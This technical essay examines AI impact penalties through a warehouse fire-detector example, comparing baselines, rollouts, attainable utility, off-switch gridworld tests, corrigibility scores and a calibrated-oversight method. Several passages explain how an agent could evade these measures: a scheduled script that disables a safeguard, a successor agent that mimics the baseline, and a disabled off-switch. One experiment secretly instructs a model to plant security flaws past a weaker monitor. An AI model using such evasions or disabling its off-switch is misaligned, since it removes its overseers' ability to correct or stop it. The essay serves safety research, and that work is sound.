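Stuart Armstrong replied that the example shows the need for a penalty that reflects what events mean to people, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon taking flight is fine. Krakovna disagreed, saying that the deviation measure should give the pedestrian more weight, but that this agent has no incentive to undo any delayed effect it has set up, whether it involves a pedestrian or a pigeon. The warehouse figures support her. Changing the weight on the building makes no difference on day 20, because both buildings have burned down.

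### Giving the detector more weight

The stepwise penalty does register the change in the detector's own setting on day 1. If the designer raises the weight on that setting from 1 to 25, the penalty for switching the detector off is larger than the 22 this adds to expected harm over a month. That may well be enough to stop the agent from doing it.

But this works only because somebody put the detector on the list. If nobody listed the phone line that carries the alarm to the night guard, or the fire door, the agent receives no penalty for disconnecting the line or wedging the door open. General penalties were meant to avoid such lists because, as Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020, adding penalties by hand misses any side effect the designer did not foresee.

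A fixed weight is also hard to set correctly, because the value of a detector depends on what else is working. In the earlier example with two identical detectors, removing the last one added 20 times as much risk as removing the spare. A higher weight also makes the open-door problem worse, because the stepwise agent would incur a penalty of 25 for restoring the detector after cutting the concrete.

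A penalty can miss a disabled safeguard even when it tracks a long list of features. Naiff and Goel review a proposal to track billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize the agent for deviations from the baseline. The proposal's hope is that anything important would disturb some of these features. Switching off a fire detector disturbs none of them until there is a fire, unless the detector is itself one of the features. Even if it is, the penalty may not increase, because one formula they give uses only the largest difference across all features. If the agent's ordinary work already shifts some feature by 5, switching off a detector with a weight of 1 adds nothing.

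A designer also can't avoid the choice by counting every physical change. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. Flicking a detector's switch would also count for far less than moving a pallet.

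Current proposals still depend on lists. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a theoretical working paper, proposes charging an agent a kind of insurance premium before each action. The premium depends on the losses forecast for the action and for a safer alternative, so it could reflect the risk of removing a safeguard. But the premium is required only for actions that affect something listed in the contract, such as a payment ledger, a production system or security permissions. Chen also exempts changes that the agent can reverse by itself, freely and at once. Switching off a fire detector might qualify because the agent can switch it back on in a second, even though doing so wouldn't stop a fire that had already spread.

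### Safeguards that depend on the agent

An agent can weaken a safeguard by doing nothing. Suppose its duties include testing the standby pump once a year, and it skips the test. Skipping the test is a no-op, so the actual state matches the stepwise baseline that day and on every quiet day afterwards. The initial inaction baseline also misses the skipped test, because an agent that had never acted would never have tested the pump. If the pump fails during a fire and the warehouse burns down, the agent receives no penalty under either baseline.

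The result follows from the purpose of these baselines. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but that these are not the agent's side effects because the agent doesn't cause them. This reasoning is sensible for an accident on the other side of town, but much less convincing for a pump failure if the owner dismissed the engineer who used to test the pump because the agent was going to take over the testing.

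Armstrong and Levinstein's original baseline, the world in which nobody ever deployed the agent, could handle this case. The engineer would still have had the job in that world, and the pump would probably have worked. But using this baseline requires working out what the owner would have done without the agent, which is harder than simulating a no-op.

An agent can also arrange for a safeguard to be removed while it is idle. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes an agent that builds a second agent to pursue its goal and then takes the no-op forever. In a deterministic world, the actual state then always matches the stepwise baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the second agent does. In the warehouse, a scheduled script would be enough. If the agent writes a script that switches off the detector at midnight, and does nothing at midnight, the detector is off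 in both the actual state and the baseline. The agent is penalized for creating the script only if the measure counts scripts, and it avoids even the penalty of 1 for switching off the detector.

### When a comparison of states misses a latent effect

In each of these cases, comparing states misses the latent effect because, every time the penalty is calculated, the actual state and the baseline match on everything the deviation measure counts, apart from the safeguard's setting. They may match because no hazard has made a difference yet, as in most months at the warehouse, or because the safeguard is also missing from the baseline, so a fire does the same damage in both.

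The stepwise baseline no longer includes the safeguard from the step after its removal. Without forecasts, the agent's total penalty for the removal is therefore w, the weight that the measure gives to the safeguard's setting, and w is zero for any safeguard that nobody listed. If fires became 100 times as likely, the risk increment would rise from 0.75 to 75 a day, but the total penalty would still be w.

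## Forecasting delayed effects and crediting repair

An impact penalty can reflect the chance of a fire if it compares possible futures as well as present states. The usual tool is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what would follow from a state if the agent did nothing more.

### Comparing two forecasts

Suppose the vase on the conveyor belt will break two steps after the agent puts it there. The penalty for this action takes three calculations:

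1. Start from the actual state, with the vase on the belt, and simulate no-ops. After two steps, the vase is in pieces.
2. Start from the stepwise baseline, in which the agent did nothing instead and the vase is still on its shelf. Simulate no-ops again. The vase stays whole.
3. Compare the two forecasts, and subtract the difference from the agent's reward immediately.

The agent therefore receives the penalty for the broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt, before the breakage becomes part of the baseline.

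Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single future time. In their tests, the planning agents simulated an action followed by no-ops up to step 9, and compared the result with that of no-ops alone. The length made no difference as long as the forecast was long enough for the relevant events to happen. Nine steps were more than enough for their off-switch test, where shutdown comes after two.

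A comparison at one time leaves out anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the forecasts at every future step and give later steps less weight. Let V be the value of something in the world, such as a building. The rollout value of a state s is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + γ³V₃ + …)

Here V₀ is the value in state s itself, and V₁, V₂ and so on are the values one step later, two steps later and onwards if the agent does nothing. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is a weighted average over the whole future. The penalty is then

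f(RV(baseline state) − RV(actual state))

where f either counts changes in both directions or counts only losses. If the designer cares about several things, the penalty is a weighted sum of such terms.

Krakovna and colleagues compute the rollout value recursively, from the current state's value and the rollout value of the state one no-op later. This shortcut works only in a deterministic environment, where a no-op can lead to only one next state. Their version of the off-switch test was not deterministic, and they had no results there for the stepwise baseline. A warehouse that may or may not catch fire presents the same problem, because the recursion would have to average over every possible next day.

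### Forecasting a fire that probably won't happen

Neither group tested a hazard as rare as the warehouse fire. The figures below come from putting the warehouse's made-up probabilities into the two groups' formulas. V is 1,000 while the warehouse stands and 0 after it burns down, and the calculation ignores the position of the detector's switch.

If a forecast covers only the single most likely future, the penalty for removing the safeguard is zero. Each day has a 99.9% chance of no fire, so the most likely future contains no fire, and the warehouse is still standing in the forecasts with and without the safeguard.

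Sampling futures at random does better, but only with many samples. A simulated month has about a 3% chance of containing a fire, so it takes about 100 simulated months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 100 samples, each month in which the detector would have saved the building adds 10 to the estimated penalty. The correct penalty is about 22, but in roughly one attempt in ten the sample contains no such months and the estimate is zero. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 4,400 samples, and the agent would need a fresh set for every action it considered.

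Researchers who test robots also need many runs to observe rare failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for its Go2 robot. At that rate, observing one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and observing a hundred takes about 280,000. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) had already argued that plain random sampling, which it guessed was used in 99% of reinforcement learning work, could not provide guarantees for highly reliable systems.

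A common remedy is importance sampling. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the tester makes failures more common in the simulation, then gives each one less weight so that the estimate is still right on average. In the warehouse, a designer could simulate only months with a fire and multiply the average loss by 0.03. About 33 of these months would give as accurate an estimate as 4,400 ordinary simulated months.

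That works because the designer already knows that fire is the hazard to simulate. According to the survey, these methods generally need many observed failures to identify where failures come from. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to AI agents, explains that if the altered simulation rarely produces one of the important routes to failure, the few cases that do turn up get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. For example, if the designer made electrical fires common but forgot arson, most estimates would be too low and an occasional one would be far too high.

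The warehouse is simple enough to average exactly, without sampling:

| Forecast | Penalty for switching off the detector |
| --- | --- |
| Single most likely future | 0 |
| Average over futures, compared after 9 days | 6.7 |
| Average over futures, compared after 30 days | 22 |
| Average over futures, discounted sum, γ = 0.9 a day | 6.7 |
| Average over futures, discounted sum, γ = 0.99 a day | 68 |
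| Average over futures, discounted sum, γ = 0.999 a day | 397 |

The discounted figures are easier to understand as forecasts of different lengths. With a daily factor of 0.9, the forecast covers 9 days on average, and 9 days at 0.75 a day gives a penalty of about 6.7. With a factor of 0.99, it covers 99 days on average. The penalty is then 68, less than the 74 that 99 days at 0.75 a day would give, because the building can burn down only once.

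The designer's choice of γ can therefore change the penalty tenfold for the same detector and fires. A short horizon underestimates the risk from neglected maintenance even more. If the standby pump has just passed a test, cancelling its later tests adds no risk for a year, so a 30-day forecast gives a penalty of zero. Even with a γ of 0.99, effects more than a year away get only 2.6% of the weight. Naiff and Goel list the need for a long enough window as one of the unsolved problems with such forecasts.

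All these figures also assume that the agent's model of the world includes fires. An agent that learned its model from two years without a fire in the warehouse might give fire a probability of zero, and then no number of samples would reveal the risk.

### Average first or compare first

Lindner and colleagues discuss a related idea, which they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. The penalty would compare the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, instead of comparing one actual course of events with one baseline course. Chance events unrelated to the agent would average out. Lindner and colleagues knew of no such penalty in 2021. It would apply to switching off the detector, which raises the probability of a burned warehouse after a month from 0.15% to 2.4%.

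But comparing probabilities can miss some of an agent's effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, a person who enters a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If the agent stops the person whenever this is about to happen, but breaks the vase itself equally often on other occasions, the vase still breaks 10% of the time. Comparing probabilities therefore gives no penalty, although the agent has interfered in one case in five. Comparing the two worlds under the same chance events, then averaging the differences, would penalize both kinds of interference. The two methods give the same penalty for switching off the detector, because doing so never saves the building.

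### An idle agent in the forecast

An inaction rollout assumes that the agent takes its current action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent can't plan its landing when it jumps. The forecast for the jump therefore includes a fall that the agent would have avoided.

The same assumption can make the penalty too small if the agent's own work is the hazard. Suppose a coding agent turns off the review of its code changes. With the earlier figures, each unreviewed change adds 1.6 to expected harm, so ten changes add 16. In the inaction rollout, however, the agent writes no more code, so the forecast harm is zero if nobody else is making changes either. Similarly, if the agent switches off the detector before cutting concrete, the forecast leaves out any sparks from the saw.

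The forecast doesn't have to assume inaction. *(In)action rollouts*, a forum post, points out that the formula works with any fixed policy, and Lindner and colleagues suggest using the agent's current one. The forecast would then include the ten code changes and the sparks again, but it would require a model of everything the agent might do. An inaction rollout only requires predicting what happens when the agent does nothing.

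The post also describes how the agent could get around the forecasts by building a second agent that watches whether the first is behaving as the forecast assumes. The second agent keeps every measured value equal to the baseline while this is true, and can do almost anything otherwise. A commenter doubts that the second agent could keep all the values equal unless it did nothing, but a simple version of the problem could arise in the warehouse. A rollout that runs past midnight would expose a script that switches the detector off at midnight, but not one that does so only on days when the agent has been working.

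### The red light

If the forecasts are accurate and the agent has been penalized for switching off the detector, should switching it back on cancel any of the penalty?

Krakovna's forum post gives the example of a car, heading for point B, that will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless the agent brakes. With inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, because the forecast includes the collision. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later brakes.

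Suppose reaching B earns 150 points, the collision carries a penalty of 100, and stopping at the light loses 1 point for the delay. The agent receives the 100-point penalty when it accelerates. If the penalty counts only losses, the agent then finishes with 50 points if it drives on and hits the pedestrian and 49 if it stops, so it has an incentive to drive on. If the penalty counts changes in both directions, braking adds another 100-point penalty, because the pedestrian survives in the actual forecast and dies in the baseline. The agent that stops then finishes with −51.

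If B were worth only 80 points, the agent would never set off, even though it could have made the journey safely.

The initial inaction baseline is a world in which the car never moved and the pedestrian is alive. Compared with this baseline, the agent loses 1 point for stopping at the light and at least 100 for driving on.

Likewise, with a 30-day forecast and the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 22 for switching off the detector. If the penalty counts only losses, switching the detector back on adds no penalty but gains the agent nothing, so the agent won't do it if it takes any effort. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, switching it back on adds another 22, bringing the total to 44, compared with 22 for leaving the building unprotected.

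A designer could instead refund the 22 when the agent restores the detector. But if the detector was off for three days, the owner bore an extra expected loss of 2.25, and a full refund would leave the agent with no charge for that loss. By contrast, some scoring rules still count the act after a repair.

### The offsetting trade-off

According to Krakovna, the stepwise baseline avoids offsetting and mishandles delayed effects for the same reason. Once the agent has been penalized for an action, the baseline includes that action's consequences. The agent therefore has no reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, but it also has no reason to brake or close the front door to prevent delayed harm.

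She distinguishes effects that are part of the task from effects that are only a means to it. The rescued vase should stay rescued because saving it was the task, whereas the car's speed was only a way of getting to B. The stepwise penalty doesn't represent this difference, so it discourages undoing either kind of effect.

She proposes going back to the initial inaction baseline, which rewards undoing, and leaving the task reward to protect whatever the task was meant to achieve. Designers would reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, not just at the moment of completion. In the earlier example, the agent lost 1 point a step for as long as the vase stayed safe. If it also earned 2 points for each of those steps, putting the vase back would save it 1 point a step but lose it 2. In the concrete-cutting job, the agent would earn its reward for each day the cut remained in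 place, so it would leave the cut alone and switch the detector back on.

Krakovna thinks this is a fair demand on the designer, because saying what counts as finished is part of saying what the agent should do. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A finished state can still have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them.
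- Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that runs a warehouse earns its reward bit by bit.
- An agent that keeps earning after the work is done has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

The shutdown objection matters most here, because the off-switch is itself a safeguard. A reward meant to make the agent restore the fire detector could also give it a reason to disable the off-switch.

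Where such a reward isn't feasible, Krakovna suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The agent's effects are then compared with a world in which it did nothing after that moment. The rescued vase is already off the belt in that world, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This requires the task reward to be infrequent, with no smaller rewards for progress along the way.

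The weak point is timing, because if the reward for the concrete arrives while the detector is still off, the new baseline has the detector off too. Krakovna notes that the penalty would still need a rollout at each restart and at the end. With a rollout at the restart, the agent would face a forecast penalty of 22 when it collects its reward, unless it switches the detector on first. This gives it a good incentive to do so if the dust has settled by then. If the dust hasn't settled, the agent incurs the penalty and has no further reason to restore anything.

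### Whether the agent will keep to its plan

One way to avoid penalizing a short outage too heavily is to base the penalty on a forecast of the agent's actual plan. An agent that intends to restore the detector after three days would receive a penalty of 2.25 at the start instead of 22. But by day 4, that penalty has already been applied. Leaving the detector off adds no further penalty under the stepwise baseline, and switching it on takes some effort, so the agent leaves it off. An accurate forecast on day 1 would have included this, and the penalty would have been 22.

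Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole policy for a fixed number of steps. This amounts to using the initial inaction baseline within that window. The agent would then have a reason to undo temporary effects before the window closed, but it would also regain the incentive for unwanted offsetting during the window, and delayed effects that appeared after the window closed would not be penalized.

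A timer is simpler. If the agent first sets the panel to turn the detector on in three days, and then switches the detector off, even an inaction rollout includes the repair, and the penalty is 2.25. Cancelling the timer later would be a new action with its own forecast and penalty. So forecasts can encourage repair, provided the agent arranges it before removing the safeguard.

The timer is a benign case of an agent restricting what happens later. In a separate forum post, Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, meaning that an agent may prefer to limit its own future choices. In his example, a robot on a grid has to walk past a red button it has no reason to press. The penalty depends on how quickly the robot could reach the button, so it changes with almost every step. If the robot can first block itself from moving south for a long time, it incurs a single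 penalty and then walks past without further penalty.

In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) concluded that the inconsistency comes from penalties that depend on the best the agent could do with its available actions, as attainable utility does, and not from restarting the baseline at every step. An agent can lower such a penalty by removing some of its own actions. If the penalty doesn't depend on those actions, it is an ordinary reward based on the previous and current states, and the agent gains nothing by restricting its own actions. Armstrong called this only "kinda time-consistent" because the agent could get the same result by entering a state in which moving south does nothing.

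An inaction rollout that values only the building is consistent by that test. The agent that leaves the detector off had no reason to restore it on day 1 either, so its preference hasn't changed. The inconsistency could still affect safeguards under the other kind of penalty. An agent penalized slightly each time it walked past the alarm panel might lock itself out of the panel, and then couldn't switch the detector back on.

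### Paying by the day

The alternative to a single penalty at removal is a penalty for each day the detector is off. At 0.75 a day, the penalty for three days is 2.25.

Suppose the concrete job is worth 10 points and requires three days without the detector. An agent charged 22 points at removal refuses the job, although the added risk is much smaller than the benefit. If the job is worth 50 points, the agent takes it, accepts the 22-point charge and leaves the detector off. With a daily charge of 0.75 points, the agent takes the job in both cases and switches the detector back on afterwards to avoid further charges. The repair stops the charge from growing but doesn't cancel the 2.25 points already charged, which match the risk the owner ran.

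The daily penalty has to be measured against a world where the detector is still on, so it can't use the stepwise baseline. It also has to change with the risk of fire. If cutting concrete makes a fire ten times as likely, the penalty for a day without the detector should be 7.5, and a flat penalty of 0.75 would encourage the agent to switch the detector off on the days when a fire is most likely.

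The daily charge fails altogether if the agent's episode ends early. An agent that finishes on day 3 incurs a charge of 2.25 and can leave the building unprotected for years. Adding a forecast at the end of the episode, as Krakovna suggests for her restarted baseline, would fix this. The agent would incur 2.25 for the days already past, and would then have to restore the detector or incur 22 for the month ahead. For cancelled pump tests, the final forecast would have to cover more than a year, because the daily charge is zero until the first missed test.

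A daily penalty doesn't suit a skipped code review, since the added risk of 1.6 doesn't grow with time. If the agent gets the review done before anyone uses the code, cancelling the full 1.6 penalty would be right, because the reviewer is as likely to catch the fault as before and no harm has had time to occur. Restoring a detector after three days wouldn't justify cancelling the full penalty, because a fire during those days would have gone unnoticed.

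## Measures of lost options

Some impact penalties measure what the agent could still achieve. Turning the detector off slightly lowers the agent's chance of keeping the warehouse standing, so such a penalty could register the change even on a day without a fire. But the two best-known measures register very little, because they are calculated as if the agent would switch the detector back on as soon as that was useful.

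### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues begin with the reachability of one state from another:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has one of 0. If γ is 1, reachability depends only on the chance that the agent ever gets there.

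Relative reachability is the average fall in reachability over all possible states s, compared with the baseline:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

States that have become easier to reach add nothing to the measure. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so the measure rises with each additional vase broken.

Attainable utility uses goals instead of states. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function r. The value Vᵣ(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued only that goal. The measure is the average change in these values, in either direction:

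d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over r of |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|

Turner and colleagues call their version attainable utility preservation. It adds up the changes and divides the sum by the total value the agent could attain across all the goals if it did nothing at this step, so the size of the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues used 30 goals by default, each with random rewards for each state, and report that five were enough to prevent side effects. They explain this by noting that different goals depend on the same things. For example, spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean factory floor.

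### A detector the agent could switch back on

Suppose one auxiliary goal is to have the warehouse still standing in 30 days, and the agent acts once a day. If the agent switches the detector off today, the best way to pursue that goal is to switch it back on tomorrow. The warehouse is then unprotected for one day, which lowers its chance of still standing on day 30 by the usual daily figure of 0.00075.

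But the agent is pursuing its task, not this goal, and may never touch the detector again. The table shows how much the chance of keeping the building falls after different periods without the detector.

| How long the detector stays off | Fall in the chance of keeping the building |
| --- | --- |
| One minute | 0.0000005 |
| One day | 0.00075 |
| 30 days | 0.022 |

Without rollouts, the measure uses the shortest time the agent could leave the detector off, even if the detector actually stays off all month. An agent that acts once a minute therefore gets a much smaller penalty than one that acts once a day, for the same month without a detector. The penalty may be smaller still if the agent could protect the building in another way, such as patrolling with a fire extinguisher, because the calculation assumes that it would do so.

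The scaling reduces the penalty further. If only one of 30 equally attainable goals depends on the building, the scaling reduces the change from 0.00075 to 0.000025. With the default weight of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.00002 points, compared with a task reward of 1 in the experiments.

Relative reachability has a similar problem, because its penalty for disabling a fire detector is not much larger than its penalty for turning off a light. With γ at 0.99, turning off a light moves every state with the light on one step further away, which lowers the reachability of those states by up to 0.01. Disabling the detector has the same effect, and the risk of fire lowers reachability by only about another 0.00075.

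Both measures work better when the agent can't undo the removal. If the agent smashes the only detector and can't get another, even the best policy leaves the building unprotected, and the chance of keeping the building falls by the full 0.022. An inaction rollout brings the penalty for a reversible removal closer to 0.022, because the agent stays idle during the forecast.

In a comment on Krakovna's forum post, Alex Turner, the first author of the attainable-utility paper, described another gap. He wrote that some effects are "too distant from the agent to count as option-loss-for-the-agent", such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, which doesn't affect any goal the agent could pursue. Similarly, an agent that manages warehouses remotely might have no auxiliary goal that depends on a particular building. Losing that building then wouldn't reduce the agent's options, and neither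 would switching off the detector. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical because they measure only the agent's own abilities, so the owner's loss of a warehouse counts only if it also limits the agent.

### The off-switch test

The measures did better in the 2019 off-switch test, where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch by moving into it. A yellow light appears one step before shutdown. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square but can't get there without disabling the switch, so the desired behavior is to accept the shutdown and earn nothing.

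Turner and colleagues compared seven agents. Five used the nine-step forecasts. The other two were the agent without a penalty and the agent marked as having no forecast.

| Penalty | Baseline | What counts | Disabled the switch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | No |
| Attainable utility | Initial inaction | Gains and losses | No |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Gains and losses | Yes |
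| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Yes |
| Attainable utility, no forecast | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction | Losses only | Yes |
| None | None | Nothing | Yes |

The first and fourth agents differ only in whether their penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. In this test, an agent that does nothing is shut down and can't achieve any goal afterward. Disabling the switch greatly increases the agent's ability compared with that baseline, so it brings a large penalty if all changes count and no penalty if only losses do.

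The starting-state baseline failed for another reason. The agent starts out running and able to avoid shutdown, so if it keeps running, what it can attain hardly changes. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner made the related point that if the current state were the baseline, the agent would receive a heavy penalty for letting itself be shut down.

Krakovna and colleagues repeated the test and confirmed the main result. With the initial inaction baseline, agents using versions of either measure that counted only losses disabled the switch, while agents using versions that also counted gains did not. This result didn't hold in another off-switch environment, in which an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues.

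The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In the repeat, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. The penalty weights may also explain the difference. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1, and Krakovna and colleagues chose the best-scoring weight for each penalty from a range of up to 300.

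Counting gains can discourage useful work, since such work often increases what an agent can do. Installing sprinklers, for example, improves the agent's chance of keeping the warehouse standing, so the agent is penalized for it. An agent can avoid this penalty too by building a second agent because, as Naiff and Goel explain, the measure ignores what the second agent can do as long as the first doesn't control it. The first agent could then accept shutdown while the second carries on without an off-switch.

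The shutdown in this test was certain, whereas a real off-switch is almost never used. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone would press the switch, disabling it would change the attainable value by 0.25, compared with 250 for a certain shutdown. The off-switch would then have the same problem as the fire detector, so the agent's success in the gridworld is weak evidence about such cases.

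### Scoring whether the switch works

A designer can avoid this problem by checking the off-switch itself. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent a separate score for keeping its off-switch working and ranks that score above the task. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down.

Nayebi first considers a one-round game. The assistant can act immediately, which disables the off-switch, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or shut the assistant down. It can also shut itself down. Neither the assistant nor the human sees the whole situation.

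The switch counts as functional if waiting, followed by a human decision to shut the assistant down, would really lead to shutdown. The switch-access score is

U₂ = −|P(switch works before the move) − P(switch works after the move)|

where both probabilities are the assistant's own beliefs. If it disables a switch that it was sure worked, it scores −1, even if nobody was ever going to press it. So this term registers a latent effect in full at the moment of removal.

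U₂ is one of five scores that the assistant combines in a weighted sum. The weights below are invented and are meant for a task score between −1 and 1.

| Score | How it works | Example weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting immediately or shutting itself down | 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the chance that the switch works is unchanged, down to −1 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
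| Low impact | 0 for no change in a set of auxiliary scores, down to −1 | 3 |
| Task | The usefulness of the result | 1 |

Nayebi's theorem requires the weights, w₁ to w₅, to fall in this order and to satisfy three further conditions:

- w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B·w₅
- w₃ > w₄/2 + B·w₅
- w₄ > 2B·w₅/|c|

Here B is the largest possible size of the task score, and c is a number between −1 and 0 that depends on the auxiliary scores in the low-impact term. In the example, B is 1 and c is −1. Under these conditions, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and it pursues the task only within those limits.

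Under the example weights, waiting scores higher than acting immediately. Acting immediately loses the assistant 14 points on deference and can gain back at most 13 (8 on truthfulness, 3 on low impact and 2 on the task).

The switch-access score isn't part of that sum, and its weight doesn't appear in any of the three conditions. Nayebi's proof shows that the assistant always waits, then assumes that waiting never disables the switch. That assumption holds in a game where acting without permission is the only way to disable the switch. But in a real workplace, a manager might approve a cable repair without realizing that it will disconnect the off-switch. The theorem doesn't cover this case, where the switch-access score could matter a great deal.

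Like the stepwise penalty for the fire detector, the formula discourages repair, because fixing a broken switch scores −1 and leaving it broken scores 0.

Approval doesn't guarantee a good result either. In one of Nayebi's examples, the human approves everything and the assistant carries out a harmful action. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human stops the assistant whenever the action's expected value, given what the human knows, is lower than that of shutdown. He also assumes that shutdown is not harmful on average.

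A second theorem allows for imperfect learning and planning. In the single-round game, the chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most proportional to its total error, which is the shortfall from imperfect planning plus four times the largest mistake in the learned score. With the example weights, a total error of 0.03 points allows a failure rate of up to 7%.

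Extending the guarantee to many rounds is harder because a large reward later could make breaking a rule now worthwhile. Without further restrictions, the proof works only if the discount factor is below 1/3, and for some choices of the low-impact score the limit is lower. At 1/3, a reward seven steps away counts for less than a two-thousandth of its value. For agents that plan further ahead, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards at a maximum size.

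The version with many rounds also measures lost human control on a scale from 0 to 1. Designers assign each action a number for how much it increases this loss, and a corrigible agent may not choose an action that makes the expected loss higher than it would be if the agent did nothing. This could catch an agent that weakens oversight a little at a time, if the designers' numbers are right.

The same kind of score would work for the fire detector. A designer could estimate the probability that the detector would sound if there were smoke, and penalize the agent for any fall in that probability. The designer would first have to name the detector as something to protect.

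### Calibrated conservatism

Another recent design doesn't require the designer to specify each safeguard. Overman and Bayati replace the value functions of attainable utility preservation with scores from a panel of overseers, which could be smaller language models, simple rules or any other source of a number. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty for action a in state s is

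Δ(s, a) = sum over i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λ·Δ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how good the action is and λ·Δ(s, a) is a penalty. An overseer could give a low score to a change that disables an alarm without having to predict a fire. But because the penalty uses absolute differences, it also applies to actions that the overseers consider safer than the default.

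The penalty weight, λ, changes after each action:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

In the simplest case, the loss ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean step. The target violation rate is α, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015, so 19 clean steps cancel one violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss then approaches the target or falls below it, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that the default action never causes a loss and that every other action gets a different score from at least one overseer, so a large enough λ always makes the agent choose the default.

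The main experiment used 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, each with a different amount of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then scored each patch ten times, with access to only four random files from the project each time. The lowest-effort patch was the default.

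| Setting | Chosen patch had a planted flaw | Issues solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the default patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Even with poor overseers, the system can meet a violation target by raising λ until it mostly chooses the default. The violation rates are close to the targets, but they therefore don't show that the overseers were good at spotting flaws. In a simpler version of the experiment, the system chose the default in 66% of cases at the 5% target. In the main experiment, the agent's solve rate at that target was only 2.3 percentage points higher than that of the default alone.

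Overman and Bayati's method adapted well when they raised the chance of a planted flaw from 20% to 80% partway through a run. With a 5% target, it chose flawed patches 6.1% of the time during the higher-risk period, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote whose threshold also adjusted over time.

The method was also tested on text-based adventure games with labels for unethical choices. In one game, a 10% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

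### Would a violation include a disabled safeguard?

Whether a measure of lost options includes latent effects depends on how the designer defines the loss. The definition in the software experiment includes them, because a flawed patch counts as a violation as soon as the system chooses it, even if no one ever exploits the flaw. One type of planted flaw was code that silently discards security-critical errors, which is much like disconnecting an alarm. But the researchers could count these violations reliably because they had arranged for the flaws to be planted.

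Overman and Bayati used a narrower definition when they compared an adjustable penalty with the original attainable-utility penalty, which is fixed. In their gridworld, an agent crossed a field where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. They counted a violation only when the agent entered a square with animals in it, so opening a gate that might let a predator in later wouldn't have counted. At similar violation rates, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable penalty and 62 with the fixed one.

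If the warehouse owner counted only destroyed buildings, every quiet day without the detector would count as a clean step and lower λ, making it easier for the agent to leave the detector off. The agent would cause a loss on only 0.075% of days, far below the software experiment's strictest target of 1%, so the guarantee would hold even if the detector stayed off permanently. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

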